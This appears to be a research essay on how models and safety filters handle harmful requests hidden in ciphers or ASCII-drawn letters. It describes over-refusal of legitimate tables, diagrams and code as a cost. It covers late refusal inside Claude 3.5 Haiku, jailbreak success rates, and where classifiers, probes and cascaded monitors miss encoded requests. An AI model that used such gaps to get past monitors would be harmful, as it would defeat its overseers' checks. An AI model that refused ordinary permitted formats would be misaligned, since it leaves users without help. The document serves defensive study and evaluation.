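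The guesses tend towards ordinary language. When Liang and colleagues put the invented publication name "Squeaker" into a sentence, DeepSeek-OCR read it as "Square". In Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues' *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), scrambling characters in Greek and Arabic text raised the error rates of five vision-language models by 11 to 42 points, compared with 3 to 6 points for two traditional systems. One model's wrong words would have been likely even without the image, but another's depended heavily on it, so not every fluent mistake came from ignoring the page.

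It is less clear that guessing makes harmful answers more likely. If a model replaces a dangerous word with an ordinary one, it will probably answer a harmless question instead of the one the user asked. If it guesses the dangerous word correctly, it can use that word to decide whether to refuse. Guessing could also hurt users with harmless requests, because a model biased toward finding danger might misread a word in a badly drawn recipe as a dangerous one and refuse to help.

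Models also differ in how readily they report that they can't read something. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) showed seven models random five-character codes, and the models rarely claimed to have read the ones that were far too small. The models differed much more on real photographs. When a detail had been lost, two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for two Claude models. The questions about photographs were multiple choice and concerned objects, so guessing was easier than it would be for a request with no listed options.

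### Understanding a word only after writing it

A model can decode a word correctly and still recognise the harm too late. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The request contained a dangerous word in pieces that the model had to put together. The model wrote the word, began to answer, and then stopped and declined.

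When the same request was in plain text, the typed word activated features for the dangerous object. These combined with the verb to activate features for making that object, then features for harmful requests in general, which led the model to begin a refusal.

The first link in this chain was missing because the model had the word only in pieces. Several processes ran in parallel, each pushing the output towards one letter. If the word had been CAT, one would have pushed towards C, another towards A and another towards T, but nothing inside the model would have represented a cat. The letters came together only in the output. The model almost always got the first three letters right but had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which makes sense if no part of it represented the whole word.

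Writing the word did not immediately fix this. Afterwards, the two most relevant harm features were only about 30% and 10% as active as on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues think the model had recognised the subject without connecting it to the request for instructions. At that point, artificially activating a feature for making the object could make the model refuse at once, but activating only features for the object itself never made refusal the most likely response.

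The model made the connection when it restated the request in its own words at the start of its answer. The features for making the object then reached about 80% of their plain-text strength. But by then the model was in the middle of a sentence, with only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse, and it refused after the sentence ended.

Haiku would get full marks for this word on a decoding test. If late recognition causes a peak in danger, that peak could therefore come when a model already decodes accurately but doesn't yet represent the meaning of what it decodes before it starts to answer, rather than at a middling decoding score. The case also suggests that a reasoning model should write out the whole request in plain words, because if it writes only the hidden word, it may still fail to connect that word with what the user wants.

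This evidence comes from one request to one 2024 model, Haiku, which wrote no reasoning before its answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they couldn't use it to show directly why the refusal didn't start earlier. A model that reads a drawn word letter by letter might assemble it in the same way, but nobody seems to have checked.

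### Tasks on which models get worse and then better

There is a precedent for a problem that grows with model size and then shrinks. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize identified eleven tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on these tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose on one.

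Their proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. On a question containing the word "not", a small model answers at random, a medium-sized one ignores the "not" and so does worse than chance, and a large one takes the "not" into account. For a drawn request, following the instruction would be the distractor task and judging it would be the real task.

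The Google researchers did not test this explanation, and recovery was often incomplete. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks. Performance on another task followed the opposite pattern, improving and then declining. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that small models still consistently beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems.

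The precedent shows that a worsening trend can reverse as models grow, so a rise in harmful answers among small models is weak evidence about large ones. The rise may not reverse, though, because the tasks in the precedent have correct answers, and general training makes models better at finding correct answers. Refusal is added by developers, and a model can become excellent at understanding requests without becoming more likely to decline them.

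Model size may not be the most important factor, either. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance recovered or leveled off on the four tasks where it had kept getting worse. For encoded text, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that refusals depended on how hard the encoding was for the particular model. Researchers looking for a peak should therefore plot harmful answers against how well each model reads the encoding, because two models of the same size may be at different stages.

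### The most harmful answers may come later

Even a clear peak in harmful answers wouldn't show where the danger is greatest, because a half-understood request often gets a useless answer. Let P be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer and q the usefulness of that answer. Exposure is then E = Pq, and as the model improves,

*E′ = P′q + Pq′*

When P is at its peak, P′ is zero and E′ = Pq′. This is positive if answers are still getting better, so exposure keeps rising after harmful answers start to become rarer. In the earlier example of a model that recognises harm exactly as often as it decodes, harmful answers are most common at d = 0.5. If the usefulness of its answers also equals d, exposure is d²(1 − d), which peaks at about d = 0.67. If the answers improved fast enough, exposure might not fall until the model was nearly fluent.

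The Yoruba results offer weak evidence for this. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 11% of requests and helpful replies to 3%, so at most about a quarter of its harmful replies were helpful. The upper limit is about two thirds for Llama-3.3-70B, which understood more, and there is no such limit for GPT-4o mini, which gave more helpful replies than harmful ones. The actual shares could be lower, because Anyanwu and colleagues don't report how many replies were both harmful and helpful, and a hateful reply can do harm without helping anyone.

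Garbled answers also offer less protection as models improve, since Zhu and colleagues found that bypassing safeguards reduced accuracy by 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus also has more knowledge to begin with, so its harmful answers would probably be more useful than Haiku's even if both lost the same share of their accuracy.

### An experiment that could find the peak

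The best test would change how legible the text is while keeping the model the same. In the Nigerian study, the six models differed in size, training data and developer, and any of these could have produced the peak. If one model gives harmful answers most often when a drawing is half legible, and less often when it is clearer or fainter, neither the model's size nor its safety training can explain the difference.

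Vohra and Xu printed codes at ten sizes, from tiny to large, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share that each model read correctly. Their test is a good template for drawn text. Researchers could vary drawn text from nearly illegible to perfectly clear and repeat the test on several sizes of one open model family, all trained on the same safety data. An open family would let them check that this data contains no drawn letters.

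At each level of legibility, they would need to measure several things separately:

| What to measure | Material | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Random strings | Context can't help the model guess |
| Understanding | Ordinary harmless sentences | The advantage over random strings shows how much context helps |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, and harmless ones with similar themes and wording | Shows whether refusals follow meaning |
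| Usefulness | Harmless questions with known answers | Measures answer quality without anyone having to collect harmful answers |
| Timing | The whole reply, including any reasoning | Catches models that begin to answer and then refuse |

Tests of reading and understanding must use harmless material, or a refusal will look like a failure to decode, as it probably did with GPT-4o mini in English. The harmless requests also have to sound alarming, given what Balani and Panda found in Amharic. Researchers should also send plain text inside the same instructions, since Llama-3.1-8B reacted to merely being told that text was encoded.

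Refusals alone would not show what a model had understood. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that placing an image after a request could change whether a model refused it, even though the model's internal activity at the words of the request stayed the same. With an open model, researchers could check for late recognition directly by measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and again after the model restates it.

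Measuring refusals would take only 20,000 replies, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests each tested at ten levels of legibility on five model sizes. At each level, the margin of error would be about 7 points for a harmful-answer rate of 40% and about 4 points for a rate of 8%. That is precise enough to detect a peak as tall as the one in Yoruba, and even the 8% peak in the example with lost words, where the rate falls to zero at both ends.

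Comparing model sizes would then show why any peak occurs. Vohra and Xu found that curves from images of different sizes moved much closer together for Claude and OpenAI models once they measured text by the number of tokens it covered, which suggested that image shrinking explained most of the difference. Researchers could similarly plot harmful answers against the share of text that each model understood. If the curves for all five sizes coincide and peak in the middle, partial comprehension is probably the cause, and models should eventually get past it as their reading improves. If larger models have lower curves at the same level of understanding, their judgement is improving for some other reason. If the curves keep rising until the text is perfectly clear and stay well above the plain-text rate, there is no safer stage after partial comprehension, and better reading will make the problem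 worse.

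## Whether filters can keep up with the models they guard

If a model misjudges a drawn request, developers' filters may still block a harmful answer. These filters are separate classifiers or monitors that check the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. But a filter that can't read the drawing won't help. If the model becomes as good at judging drawn requests as it is at reading them, and the filters lag behind, the safety gap will move to the filters.

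A filter has to check every conversation, so developers want it to be cheap to run and usually choose a small model that answers immediately. Hou and colleagues' tests showed that both traits make a model worse at reading layout. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the harm gap, cite work from 2026 in which deployed filters missed requests in encodings they could not decode.

The exposure formula can include a filter. Let c be the share of otherwise harmful answers that the filter stops:

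*E = d(1 − b)(1 − s)(1 − c)q, with c = r·j*

Here r is the chance that the filter can read the request, and j is the chance that it flags the request once it has read it. Take the late-stage model from the earlier example, with an exposure of 0.095 in drawn letters and 0.05 in plain text, and let j be 0.95:

| | No filter | Filter that reads everything | Filter that reads a tenth of drawn requests |
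|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Drawn letters | 0.095 | 0.0048 | 0.086 |

Without a filter, the model is about twice as exposed in drawn letters as in plain text. With the filter that reads drawings badly, it is about 34 times as exposed in drawn letters as in plain text. The ratio rises because nearly all of the filter's protection is in plain text, although the filter doesn't increase exposure in either format.

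These figures are for a filter that checks only the request. Filters that check the reply have an advantage against drawn letters. The CAT drawing took about ten tokens per letter, and the models that Huang and colleagues tested drew maps worse than they read them, so a long answer in drawn letters would take many tokens and probably be garbled. Most answers to drawn requests should therefore be in ordinary text, which a small filter can read. Ciphers are more compact and give reply filters less of an advantage.

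### Training a filter on transformed text

One remedy is to train the filter on unusual forms of text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. They used a model without safety training to write requests and replies of each kind. They then translated and paraphrased these texts, applied known jailbreaking techniques to them, and combined the changes. They also added large sets of harmless text to limit false alarms.

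The changes preserve meaning, so each example keeps its label and nobody has to decode it by hand. With the filters, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out of training, compared with 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

A developer could use a short program to turn the same labelled requests into letters drawn with typed characters, but a small filter might not learn to read them. Jia and colleagues' training worked with images but not with typed drawings, so a filter for drawn text might do better if it received the text as a picture.

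Sharma and colleagues also train the input filter to block requests that try to set up a code, or that ask for a reply nobody could understand without seeing the request. The filter then doesn't have to decode anything, so its small size matters less. But it reacts to the form of a request, much as a model does in blanket refusal, so it could also block a teacher who wants a cipher puzzle for a class.

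### Judging the request and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses in filters that check requests and replies separately. Some requests looked harmless until the model began to answer, and some replies looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the request. The paper replaces these filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it. If the classifier can't read a drawn request, it may still recognise the subject from the first plain sentences of the answer.

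Paid testers attacked four systems. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
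| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe on the main model, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are so small that, if the exchange classifier were no better than the separate filters, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the questions and payments changed between tests. Experts outside the paid programme also broke the third system completely, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

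The third system saves money by running a small classifier on everything and sending only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger, better one. The smaller classifier was about a third the size of the larger one, which was built from the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and together they guarded Claude Opus 4. If the smaller classifier can't read an encoded exchange and labels it harmless, the larger one never receives it. A developer could instead have the smaller classifier forward anything it can't read, which takes computing time but doesn't refuse the user anything.

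Filters also reduce harm indirectly, by pushing attackers towards disguises that make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks of the kind that the older filters handled badly. Each question has four options, so after the earlier correction for guessing, the model kept about 15% and 49% of its normal performance. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less accuracy under jailbreaks, so this protection will probably shrink as models improve.

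### Rewriting the request in plain words

A system can also translate the request before judging it. The guardrail that Broomfield and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the request, including any images, as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The main model receives the plain version. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal.
3. If it doesn't refuse, the main model answers the original request.

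This forces the translation that a reasoning model might not make by itself. It raises w in the earlier formula, the share of decoded requests that the model writes out in plain words, to nearly 1. It also presents those words as a user's request, the form in which the model learned to refuse, instead of leaving them within the model's own reasoning.

Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with two image formats that had produced many harmful answers. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia system that uses a language model to moderate the conversation. In the last column, every harmful request that did not get a harmful answer counts as refused.

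| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Rough harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% | 43 points |
| With NeMo | 7% | 42% | 51 points |
| With rewriting | 6% | 17% | 77 points |

NeMo and the rewriting guardrail look equally good on harmful requests, but NeMo gets its score largely by refusing requests in general, including harmless ones. The rise from 13% to 17% on harmless requests under rewriting could be due to chance, because the set of harmless requests was so small.

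The method depends on the quality of the rewrite. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, and they used GPT-4o for both jobs. This is the most direct way to achieve safety-capability parity, but it is expensive. A harmless request needs a rewrite, an answer to the plain version and an answer to the original, so the cost could more than double. The rewriter can also lose the harmful part of a request. DeepSeek-OCR tended to replace unusual words with ordinary ones, and a rewriter that did the same to a half-legible drawing would produce a harmless instruction. The main model would then pass that instruction and move on to the original, where only its own refusals could prevent a harmful answer.

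### Reading the main model's own activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's internal activity as input. The main model has already decoded the drawing, so the probe doesn't have to. In the filter formula, r should be close to 1 for every request the main model understands.

Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

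*zₜ = W·ψₜ + β*

Here ψₜ is the activity at token t across all the model's layers, W holds the weights, and β is a constant. A high score zₜ indicates harm. Averaging the score over 16 tokens during training keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm.

The training labels cover whole conversations, but two conversations can begin identically and harmlessly before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless with little penalty. This suits encoded requests, where the harm may become apparent only after the model has decoded the words.

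A probe adds almost no computation. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of them, nearly as good as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked best because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

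Probes could help most with a model like the hypothetical model D, which can read every encoded request but refuses very few. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal, so a probe could detect harm in a request that the model was about to answer.

But understanding the words doesn't guarantee a clear harm signal. The signal was weaker in languages with little training text, and the harm direction that Zhang and colleagues learned from plain text worked less well on unseen encoded requests. Probes may therefore need to train on encoded examples too. The 1.4% figure is an average over many kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how well probes work on drawn letters.

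The timing of the probe's checks also matters. In the case described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku connected a pieced-together word with the rest of the request only after it had begun to answer. Anthropic's probe keeps checking during the reply, so it could catch this. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a similar system from Google DeepMind checks only inputs, so it might miss it.

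### Asking the model, or translating its activity

Anthropic now also has Claude assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response, and Claude generates an assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. Because the same model has the conversation and assesses it, any improvement in how well the model reads text also applies to the assessment. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

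On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, only about 7% of flagged conversations would be harmful. That is tolerable for choosing what to review, but automatic blocking would stop far too many harmless conversations. The comparison also leaves out encoded conversations that both Claude and the stronger classifier missed, though self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

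A model might misreport its own conversation, so researchers would like to read its internal activity more directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One turns internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions capture real information about the activity. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description and fed the rebuilt activity back into Claude Opus 4.6, the model changed its planned rhyme about half the time.

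In principle, this could show whether a model had understood a drawn word before it wrote anything. But nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true, and they often get the theme right but the details wrong. When the text is about a dynasty, for example, the description might name a king the text never mentions. In a safety filter, that kind of mistake could make a question about storing a chemical safely look like one about misusing it. The translator is also about as large as the main model, so running it on every token would take a lot of compute.

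Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Invented details are probably part of the reason. Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found this decline when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A filter that looked for a plain-text copy of a drawn request in the model's reasoning would find one less often. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

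### What unusual formats cost legitimate users

Many people have good reasons to send text that looks strange. Programmers paste directory trees, tables and Base64 strings, engineers draw circuits in keyboard characters, and people writing in Russian or Greek use some letters that look like Latin ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the argument that refusing look-alike text is correct because few legitimate users send it, but they take no position on it. That argument would be much harder to make for tables and code.

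A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a complete failure for these users. Anthropic's system with a probe refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an ASCII diagram and a filter wrongly blocked every one of them, that rate would rise only to 0.06%, and the developer would probably not notice.

Standard tests of unnecessary refusal don't cover encoded text. Zhang and colleagues searched the papers behind XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used tests, and found no mention of encodings, ciphers or ASCII art. They point out that false alarms from a defence against encoded attacks should be measured on harmless text in the same encoding, because results on plain text are little guide to how the defence treats encoded text.

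To test a filter on drawn text, developers would need everyday diagrams, tables and code to measure how often it wrongly blocks ordinary users. They would also need harmless drawn requests on the same themes as the harmful ones, to check whether the filter responds to meaning or only to subject and format. The samples have to be large, because if a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean result on 100 examples therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, and showing that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than one ASCII diagram in a thousand would take about 3,000 diagrams without a false alarm.
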